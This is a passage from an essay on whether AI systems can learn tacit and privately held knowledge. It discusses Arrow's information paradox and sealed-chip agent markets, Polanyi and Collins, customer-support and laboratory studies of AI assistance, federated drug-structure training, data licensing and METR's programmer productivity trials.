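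Owners of private information often keep it to themselves. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 1,600 new ventures seeking investment, which found that many partnerships never formed, possibly because the founders feared that the investor would copy their idea. Confidentiality agreements give some protection, but the founder has to notice a breach, prove it and pay for a lawsuit.

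A more intelligent buyer has no obvious advantage here and may be at a disadvantage. It could reconstruct an invention from a smaller hint, so a sensible owner would reveal less to it.

### Buyers that can forget

The paradox depends on the buyer remembering what they have seen, but a program can be made to forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market built on this idea. Each buying agent had a question and a budget, and selling agents offered it priced passages from 725 research papers. The buyer read the passages, paid for those it chose, and lost all memory of the rest.

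For each question, one passage was known to contain the answer. GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only that passage 17 to 18 percentage points more often when they could read the passages before buying than when they saw just the titles. GPT-3.5 improved by only about 5 points. These models are very old by late-2026 standards, and a current one would presumably judge the passages better. But the simulation erased the buyers' memories, so it didn't test the harder problem of giving a real seller some assurance that the buyer hasn't kept a copy.

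Stephenson and colleagues propose to get that assurance from trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Inside one, an inventor's agent explains the invention in full to an investor's agent, and the two negotiate. If they agree, the chip releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation. Suppose an invention would earn £1 million with the investor's help and £400,000 without it. If the investor could take the idea, the inventor would keep quiet and earn £400,000. Inside the chip, the agents can safely agree to split the extra £600,000 equally, leaving the inventor with £700,000 and the investor with £300,000.

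This works only while the expected penalty for stealing the secret exceeds the expected gain. If a chip's operator has a 50% chance of getting caught when he breaks in, and the penalty is £1 million, he will be tempted by any secret worth more than £1 million. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the key among several operators. If three of them must conspire, the chance that none gets caught is one in eight, and each receives a third of the proceeds, so the secret is safe up to £21 million. But this calculation assumes that the three risks of detection are independent, and an attacker who found an undetectable flaw in one chip could use it on every chip of the same design. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists several kinds of attack that researchers have already demonstrated on such chips.

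The agents must also trust the chip. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they had no protection and 0.45 when they were told they were inside a sealed chip. A successful technical proof of the chip raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. Three of the ten models revealed less after a successful proof than after simply being told about the chip. The experiment used no sealed chip and the proofs were fake, so the more suspicious models were right, although Bottazzi and Park treat their response as a failure to recognise safety. The results still suggest that owners will need agents trained for this kind of market.

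Even perfect forgetting doesn't protect a buyer from a seller who tells only part of the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example whose numbers can be applied to the frost. Suppose the greengrocer thinks there is a 10% chance that peaches will double in price. News of the frost raises this to 40%, but learning that growers elsewhere have a large crop lowers it to 20%. If she pays according to how much the news changes her forecast, the wholesaler earns more by mentioning only the frost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buyer's agent inspect offers of information about the first offer, then offers about those, and so on for several rounds, before it decides what to buy. That would probably catch many half-truths, as long as somebody else knows the missing fact and finds it worth selling.

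Cryptography offers a way to avoid depending on sealed chips. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, designed a protocol that lets a buyer's agent rank documents it cannot read and pays the seller only when valid information arrives. But a highly relevant document can still be wrong. Stephenson and colleagues object similarly to schemes in which a seller proves chosen facts about a secret without revealing it, because true facts can mislead. For example, a buyer who learns that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel may expect a forklift and get an elephant. Sometimes the proof also gives away the most valuable part of the secret, since rivals gain a lot just from learning that something is possible.

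None of these methods removes the problem with the melon. The greengrocer could send her agent into a sealed chip with instructions to say that the melon is worth 48p to her, but the theorem already covers that case, because the chip does the same job as a referee who keeps what each side tells him secret. Documents can help with some facts, such as what the wholesaler paid. If his agent can show genuine invoices, he can't overstate the amount, and if he refuses to show them, the greengrocer may reasonably suspect that the wholesaler paid less than he claims. But she has no similar document to prove what a melon is worth to her.

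Forgetting helps more when the melons are sold over ten weeks. Schlegel and Sun argue that traders who can credibly forget past dealings sometimes bargain better, because the other side no longer needs to guard against how they will use the information later. If the wholesaler's program provably erased each week's sales, the greengrocer could buy at 60p in the first week without giving him a reason to raise her price in the second. He would lose the chance to learn from her purchases, but he would sell more melons.

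## Tacit knowledge and whether machines can learn it

A greengrocer can test peaches with her thumb but can't explain how she does it. Better bargaining rules and buyers that forget can't help a machine learn her method, because she isn't hiding it.

### Polanyi on what people can't tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skills "tacit" knowledge. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face from thousands of others without being able to say how. The police could help a witness reconstruct a face from pictures of noses and mouths, but Polanyi pointed out that the witness still had to match the pictures to a memory and couldn't explain how they did that either.

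He also described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to expect the shock at the right moments, but they couldn't say which syllables came before it.

Polanyi thought this happens because we rely on some things while attending to others. Someone who explores a dark cave with a stick feels pressure in the palm but attends to the rock at the far end. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers may lose her place in the music. Polanyi thought theory was useful, since an engineer understands a machine more deeply than its operator does, but he didn't think it could replace skill. In his example, a thorough schooling in "the theory of the motorcar" does not make anyone a driver.

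### Collins's three kinds

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is the kind people could state but don't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that the learner needs to hear it. The greengrocer may never mention that she moves the peaches at eleven, when the sun reaches the shelf, because nobody has asked. She could easily say so, so this isn't tacit knowledge in the strict sense. But Collins notes that it feels the same to a learner, who has to spend time with her to get it.

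Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of lean, the radius of the turn has to grow with the square of the speed:

radius = speed² / (*g* × tan(lean)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

A cyclist who leans over by five degrees at 5 metres a second has to steer round a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At 10 metres a second, the radius is about 117 metres. Cyclists follow this rule relating speed, lean and radius without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't help them, because they would fall off before they finished the calculation. Collins attributes this to the limits of the human body, and gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle topples more slowly and a rider would have more time to think. A machine can do the calculation hundreds of times a second,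 and engineers have built bicycles that balance without a rider.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Collins says machines can do much of a master baker's work, but somebody still has to judge how much a loaf can vary and remain acceptable, which depends on what people in that society expect of bread. Similarly, a martial artist could win a bout with a baseball bat but knows it wouldn't be a proper win. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", though he doesn't rule out that some genius will manage it.

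### What the laser builders couldn't read

Collins was studying tacit knowledge before he had heard of Polanyi. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Because the laser either worked or didn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the necessary knowledge. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

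Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or exchanged staff with it, and often needed more than one visit. Two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser failed.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how the laser's circuit diagrams left out how short one lead had to be. The laser needed a pulse of electricity too short for an arc to form. The pulse came from a capacitor about as big as a car battery, and people working from a diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. But a long lead has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. Other things being equal, four times the inductance makes the pulse about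 twice as long, and with the long lead the laser didn't work. In laboratories with a working laser, the capacitor hung upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. Visitors could copy the frame even if neither they nor their hosts understood why it mattered.

The information that source laboratories did share could also mislead people. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that talking to its neighbours could have saved it about six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

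Some scientists who feared competition deliberately volunteered nothing. They answered visitors' questions truthfully, but visitors didn't know what to ask. So the study is partly about private information, and Collins later said that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning that it could have been explained but wasn't. He had also chosen a new device because it would show the problem clearly, so learning from papers is probably easier in most cases than it was in this one.

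Collins also accepted that contact was not the only way, since somebody could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a later version. One Canadian scientist worked out from experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people there had thought insignificant. A machine with extensive knowledge of pulsed circuits might also have identified the long lead as a possible problem, and it could have tested the idea in an afternoon.

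*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a slower case. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how long it rings after being struck. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had claimed values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while no Western laboratory got above about 50 million. Much depended on hanging the crystal so that the thread holding it drained hardly any energy. In 1998, Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow and a Russian spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit succeeded. The Russian came back in 1999, and after another week's work they measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later did the same at Stanford with no Russian present.

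Collins lists several ways such skills become routine. More people pick them up from one another, scientists discover why a trick works and write it down, or somebody builds an instrument that makes the trick unnecessary. But new experiments keep creating skills that nobody has described. A machine that learned only from publications would therefore always be somewhat behind the people in the laboratory.

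### Learning from examples

In 2014 the economist David Autor called the problem this creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox". Somebody has to write down every step of a traditional computer program, and people can't write down steps they can't state. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping decades before they could reliably recognise a cat, which toddlers can do.

Machine learning avoids the paradox because the programmer doesn't have to supply the rule. Suppose a machine photographs some peaches, presses each with a small rod and measures how far the skin gives. Someone later records which peaches have gone soft. The machine then searches for a rule that would have sorted them correctly.

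The machine may need only a few hundred peaches. A rule that is wrong about more than one peach in 20 has at most a 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> chance of sorting *n* randomly chosen peaches correctly. If the machine considers a million rules, the chance that even one rule that bad sorts 330 peaches correctly is at most 1,000,000 × 0.95<sup>330</sup>, or just under 5%. With a trillion rules, about 600 peaches are enough to keep that chance under 5%. The calculation assumes that one of the rules is right and that future peaches resemble the sample, so the machine could easily make mistakes on a new variety.

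The machine learns from what happened to the peaches, so it doesn't need the greengrocer here. If it learned from her opinions instead, it would copy her mistakes too. Nobody has to be able to read the rule it finds, which may consist of millions of numbers. Codification only requires that people can store those numbers, copy them and use them in another shop. Knowledge gained by touch can therefore be passed on even if nobody ever puts it into words.

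Driving is the best-known case. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that turning left across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding rules for it. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional help from a person. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

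Self-driving cars refute the conclusion many people drew from Polanyi, that a machine can't do a task if people can't explain how they do it. They don't refute what Polanyi wrote about driving, because the cars didn't learn to drive from the theory of the motorcar alone. Engineers gave them examples, practice in simulators, detailed maps and laser scanners that measure distance better than eyes do. The cars reached much the same result as a human driver by partly different means.

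Driving has a collective side too. A driver who edges forward at a junction is signalling that he intends to go, and others have to judge whether he means it. The taxi company Waymo has used remote staff to respond to requests for guidance from its cars in confusing situations. These situations are rare enough that a few people can support many cars.

### The best agents' habits

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, tested whether a machine can pick up skilled workers' habits and pass them on. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions by online chat for a large American software company. During the study, 1,636 of the agents gained access to an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore.

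The agents got the assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare the change in each agent's work with the change among agents who didn't yet have it. Managers decided who got it when, so the timing was not fully random, but a small randomised pilot found effects in the same direction.

Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

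We would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the best agents' habits, because those agents already had them. The assistant learned from past chats labelled with how long they took and whether the agent solved the problem. Its developer also marked which agents were top performers. Good agents, for example, tend to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and the model could learn this from the chats without anyone writing it down as a rule.

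Two further findings support this explanation. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not of those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar agents' writing was, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between the most and least skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the less skilled agents' writing changed more. For comparison, an agent's own chats from one month to the next scored about 0.67.

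Neither finding is conclusive. The assistant rarely broke down, and the chats during its breakdowns may have been unusual. It also improved agents' English and gave them links to technical documents, which would help beginners most even if it had learned nothing tacit. But supplying facts can't explain the whole gain, because agents kept some of it when the assistant was off.

The assistant could learn these habits only because the software company had kept its agents' chats and let the AI company use them. A model trained only on public text would have learned how polite people write, but not which answers worked for this company's customers. Future versions may also have less to learn from, because the best agents came to follow the suggestions as often as everyone else did and so were contributing fewer ideas of their own.

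A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gave similar results. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents with an AI assistant replied faster and received higher customer ratings, but the assistant may have disrupted the work of top performers.

### Novices in a laboratory

Customer support by chat takes place entirely in text, which suits a language model, but laboratory work also needs hands and eyes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly divided into two groups. One could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks without a human teacher, and the staff who judged the results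 didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The biggest difference on an individual task was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this could have been chance. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

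The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models, but not a smaller, useful one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe.

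The novices without AI also did much better at growing cells than Hong and colleagues had expected. People usually learn this from a mentor, because it takes clean technique and an eye for healthy cells. More than half of these novices managed it with websites, videos and repeated attempts, so some of the knowledge that seemed to need a teacher can evidently be learned without one.

AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of these tasks, and that the models often did better still when they worked alone. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hands-on work. Neither tested whether a machine could learn the manual skill. In the laboratory trial, a model had to describe the skill to a beginner,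 which is roughly what Polanyi said couldn't be done. A robot with cameras could practise the skill without needing a description.

### Conversations that models don't hear

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously mostly by talking to one another in small groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations. They think this is a more basic lack than not having hands. Collins had once sent several physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the usual way of detecting gravitational waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. The physicists said they wouldn't, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style struck them as cranky.

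They accept that models could learn from recorded speech, and even imagine placing one among the physicists. But they warn that experts control who joins their conversations, and that a model trained on everybody's speech would have no such filter. This problem seems manageable for a laboratory that records only its own meetings.

In April 2025, they also gave 20 language models a new version of a well-known puzzle. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping to win a car, and the host then opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from one-third to two-thirds. In the new version, the players have survived an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, but ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

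The result is less striking than it looks, because Collins and Thorne left out four other people, two who gave no reasons and two who disputed the original puzzle. The question also doesn't say what the survivors want, so a good answer depends on guessing why anyone would mention an apocalypse. Those models missed that reason, which is arguably a piece of collective knowledge.

But Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer only because people write down more answers. This is hard to reconcile with AI systems proving theorems that nobody had proved before. They make an exception for fields with fixed, agreed procedures, where they expect machines to contribute. These may include mathematics, but probably not judging whether a borrower is honest.

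### The bank manager's doubts

A Cosmos Institute essay uses the example of a bank manager to argue that more data won't enable machines to learn tacit knowledge. A business owner asks her for more time to repay a loan, and something about his posture or the rhythm of his speech makes her uneasy. The bank might store a transcript of the meeting, the accounts and whether he eventually repaid, but not the handshake or the pauses. Somebody has already decided what to record, and the essay argues that this decision requires the judgement the machine is supposed to learn.

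Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are much more optimistic in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI is already extracting tacit know-how from transcripts, vehicle data and recordings of where experts look, so that it can be copied elsewhere. The bank could do something similar by recording the pauses and filming the handshake.

The Cosmos Institute is right that every recording leaves something out, but the bank manager misses things too. She can't see the borrower's account at another bank, and she has met hundreds of borrowers, while a model might learn from millions. The details missing from the recording matter only if they would improve the prediction, which the bank can test.

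Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers the same 5% risk of default, the bank lends to all of them, and 50 default. The manager who met them had doubts about 100. If about five of those 100 default, her doubts added nothing. If 12 do, compared with 38 of the other 900, she probably noticed something the model didn't account for. The bank can then retrain the model with recordings of the meetings included and repeat the comparison with new borrowers. If her doubts no longer help to predict who defaults, the recordings contained whatever she was noticing.

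In practice, the bank manager would refuse some of the loans she doubted, and nobody would find out whether those borrowers would have repaid. The bank could make a few of these loans anyway as an experiment, at some cost. It could also compare strict managers with lenient ones, if they see similar borrowers.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used a comparison like this in a 2018 study of New York judges deciding which defendants to release before trial. The judges saw the defendants in court, while a program used only their age, charges and criminal record. The researchers estimated that the program could have cut the number who failed to return to court by about a quarter without jailing more people. What the judges noticed in person seems to have misled them more than it helped. Bank managers may be better at this, especially with customers they have known for years, but their confidence about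 a borrower doesn't show that they are right.

The Cosmos Institute also considers a machine that talks to borrowers and learns from the results. The institute objects that the manager has to balance the bank's profit against her reputation and her relationship with the customer, and can't reduce these to a single score. That is a good reason for people to set the machine's goals, but it doesn't show that the machine can't learn to spot a borrower in trouble.

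Slow feedback is a more practical difficulty. The peach machine gets feedback on Monday, and a support agent usually knows within the hour whether a customer's problem has gone away. A business loan may take five years to go wrong, and by then borrowers may have learned which pauses make a bank suspicious. A newly hired manager waits just as long to learn whether her doubts were justified, and she sees far fewer loans than a machine would.

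## Knowledge held in private databases and inside firms

To learn which business loans go bad, a model needs records of millions of loans, and competing banks hold most of those records. Much of what other companies know is also already written down, so a machine could learn from it quickly, but only the owner has access to it.

A fruit wholesaler's ledger shows which growers' crates came back and which shops pay late. Supermarkets keep years of purchase records for each loyalty-card holder, software companies keep their source code, and chip factories keep the temperatures and timings for hundreds of production steps. Laboratory notebooks record many failed experiments that journals rarely publish. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on nearly 4,000 chemical reactions from their laboratory's notebooks, including many failures, and used it to choose conditions for growing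 new crystals. The model's choices worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' choices. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from including the failures, but a model trained only on successes will struggle to learn what to avoid.

Companies keep such records private mainly because competitors could use them. Privacy law also limits what they can do with customers' data, including selling it. Trade-secret law in America and Europe gives them another reason, because it protects a secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. A chip maker that shared its settings freely could lose the right to sue anyone who copied them.

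Nobody has a sound estimate of what share of valuable knowledge is private. Outsiders can't list what companies hide, and the amount of data is a poor measure of its value. A year of warehouse security video takes up far more space than the settings for a chip factory, but the settings are worth more. Researchers can measure the benefit of access to private knowledge only in particular cases, and economists can model the losses from secrecy.

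### What secrecy costs

Only one person can eat a peach, but a thousand firms can learn from the same sales records at once. Economists call goods like these records nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of an economy around this property. Each firm's output in the model depends on its workers and its data:

output = labour × data<sup>η</sup>

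The exponent η measures how strongly output depends on data, and Jones and Tonetti suggest it is between about 0.03 and 0.10. If it is 0.06, a firm with ten times as much data and the same workers produces 10<sup>0.06</sup> times as much, or about 15% more.

Every sale also creates data, as every mile driven by a self-driving car does. Extra output brings extra data, which brings a little more output. Including all the rounds of this feedback changes the exponent to η/(1 − η) and raises the gain to 16%. If sharing gave every firm ten times as much data for each unit it sold, output would rise by between 7% and 29% across the suggested range of η. That would be a very large gain for an economy, but far too small to count as a singularity.

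Firms in the model withhold data because a rival that learns more about them is more likely to replace them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of hospitals that train software to recognise skin cancer from labelled images. Each hospital could use all the others' images, and patients everywhere would benefit. Suppose one hospital's images would be worth £1 million to everyone else, but buyers would pay only £200,000 because most of the benefit goes to patients. If the hospital expects to lose £300,000 to better-equipped rivals, it will refuse to sell, even though selling would leave people £700,000 better off overall.

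Their main result is that giving consumers ownership of the data they generate can come close to the best possible outcome. A patient has no business to lose, so she can sell the same images to every interested hospital and hold back only what she wants to keep private. In their numerical examples, a government ban on data sharing to protect privacy could do more harm than firms do by hoarding data.

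The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, objects that these conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The definitions do matter, because a report that a ship is half empty stays accurate after a hundred traders have heard it, but they can't all use the same space. Consumer ownership also wouldn't release a factory's process settings or a laboratory's failed experiments, since customers didn't generate them. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu on how secrecy about failures leads firms to waste effort repeating research that others already know to be a dead end.

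More data isn't always much use, either. Another study they cite found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so doubling the improvement took four times as many weeks. Data on more products in the same category hardly helped. The greengrocer might learn less than she hoped from a rival's records of plums.

### Five drug companies and one model

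The best measurement of what private data adds comes from protein structure, where AlphaFold 2 had relied on a public archive. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a drug designer needs to know how the two fit together. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more in their own files, and by one industry estimate their private structures may outnumber the whole public archive.

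Apheris, a Berlin company, arranged for AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda to train a model together without showing one another their data. They used federated learning, in which each company trains its own copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the adjusted parameters (the numbers that determine the model's predictions) to a central server. The server averages them, giving more weight to companies with more data, and sends the result back for another round. If a company with 8,000 structures raises one parameter by 0.4 and a company with 2,000 raises it by 0.1, the shared model raises it by 0.34.

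The companies started from OpenFold3, an openly available model built to do what AlphaFold 3 does, and trained it on 20,167 private structures. They tested it on 1,056 others that they had held back from training. The table combines Apheris' results with figures from *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (DeepTech, 2026) for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the test.

| Model | Structures where it predicted the contact region well | Structures where it put the drug molecule in the right place |
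|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the private training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after the private training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

To test whether the extra training helped only because it included newer public structures, the team trained another copy of the model only on public data up to November 2025. DeepTech reports that this copy did clearly worse. The shared model also beat every model trained on a single company's data, so pooling added something that no member could have got from its own data.

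These are large gains from a modest amount of data. But Apheris sells the technology, and the test structures came from the same five companies, which makes the private data look as relevant as possible. Nobody had yet compared the model with the newest systems or tried it on public tests. The model still put the molecule in the wrong place more than half the time. An earlier project, MELLODDY, used federated learning at ten drug companies between 2019 and 2022 to predict how small molecules behave. People in the industry generally thought the improvement was slight.

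Federated learning is also a partial answer to Arrow's paradox, since the companies exchange what a model has learned without showing the structures. The team tried to extract training data from the finished model and recovered nothing usable. But the results haven't become public knowledge, because the members own the model.

Outsiders can sometimes get round a closed archive by making the measurements themselves. OpenBind, a British-led project, plans to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules within five years and publish them all. It released its first data in August 2026. Better reasoning may also help. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has a model that reportedly works well on molecules very unlike those it was trained on. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory built OpenFold3, told Scientific American that this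 suggested Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel". Isomorphic keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better design and how much from better data.

Some gaps would remain even if every drug company shared its data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* points out that proteins in cells vibrate and move among water and ions, which laboratory snapshots of crystals don't capture. BioCentury (2026) adds that joint training can't make up for observations that the whole industry lacks, especially about how drugs move through living bodies and whether they work in patients. Companies would first have to run experiments to collect those observations.

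### What AI developers pay for

AI developers have also started paying for data, including some that isn't on the public internet. In its 2024 stock-market filing, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the *Journal*'s publisher, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Much of this material was already visible to anyone with a browser or a subscription, so developers were paying partly for permission and convenient access.

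AI developers get closer to hidden knowledge when they pay experts to write tasks. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to build financial models for deals such as company flotations and write accompanying instructions. A bank won't sell its clients' files, but a former employee can codify how to build the spreadsheet without using any client's figures. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts for AI developers, said that month it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

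This spending is strong evidence that developers don't expect cleverer models alone to supply what is missing. It doesn't measure the knowledge's value, because prices depend on bargaining as well as usefulness. The bankers are also re-creating typical work, so they can show a model how a good analyst values a factory, but not what a particular bank learned last month about a borrower.

Developers also want the real documents. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs, after removing confidential information. Each contractor therefore decides what is confidential, and a former employer may disagree.

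### What workers learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, study their mistakes and improve with practice. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They did some tasks passably on the first attempt, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he would a new employee.

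He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once and leaves, and the teacher gives the next student, who has never touched the instrument, notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes are.

A new assistant in the greengrocer's shop may be brighter than the greengrocer and still get the order wrong for a month. After a year he knows that the school orders late and that the café's owner says "ten" when she means a dozen. These facts weren't secret, and a customer database might hold some of them, but he learned the rest by being there when they mattered.

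A language model can take in context while it works, but it can consider only a limited amount at once. A million tokens, for example, is about 750,000 words, and somebody who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words in a working day gets through that in under eight weeks. Developers have therefore given models ways to keep notes. Assistants save details from past conversations and look them up later, and programming agents read and update files of advice about a project. Such notes would easily preserve that "ten" means a dozen, but they are much less useful for a skill like pressing peaches, which is Patel's point about the saxophone.

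The alternative is continual learning, in which the model's parameters keep changing as it works. This is difficult because training a model on something new can make it worse at things it could do before. It has worked in narrow settings. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, said it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day according to which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. But the company had hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from, while the greengrocer's assistant may have only two examples.

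General-purpose models had not got much further by late 2026. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that developers train most AI in a handful of places and then freeze it, so it learns little from the people it works with. Thinking Machines makes tools for customising models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. It also claims that working knowledge changes too constantly for anyone to record in a database. That is too strong as a general rule. The school's late orders would fit in a database, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

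Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any office work. Copies of a single model could then work in every trade and combine everything they learned, whereas an employee who changes jobs takes only her own experience with her. He thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence without further advances in its design. But the owners of the knowledge could restrict this sharing. A bank might welcome a model that learned from its staff and still forbid it to share what it learned with a competitor.

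### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment that bears on Patel's argument. It recruited 16 programmers with years of experience on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (plausible range 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

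The AI could read the code, but the programmers also knew things that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking function had to stay as it was or which changes the other maintainers would reject. METR thought this unwritten knowledge probably contributed to the slowdown. It suspected that the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and the programmers' having too much faith in it also contributed, but the trial couldn't separate these causes. AI slowed the programmers more on tasks they already knew well. We would expect this if Patel is right, but it could also be because someone who already knows the answer has less to gain from help.

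That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR 2026). Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. This time they took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time with AI, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

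METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore left out many of the cases where AI helped most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of programmers' time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially.

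In a METR survey published in May 2026, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by an average of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, since its programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

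The later results make it likely that AI had begun to save experienced programmers time by early 2026, though nobody has measured well how much. The programmers who returned for the second trial presumably still knew a lot about their projects that wasn't written down. If AI nevertheless went from slowing them down to speeding them up, better models may have inferred more of that knowledge from the code or found it out by running the code. Software suits this approach unusually well because a test can show within seconds what a change breaks. But the programmers had also had months to learn which tasks to give to AI, and METR's data can't separate the two explanations.

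### The enzyme that two groups found

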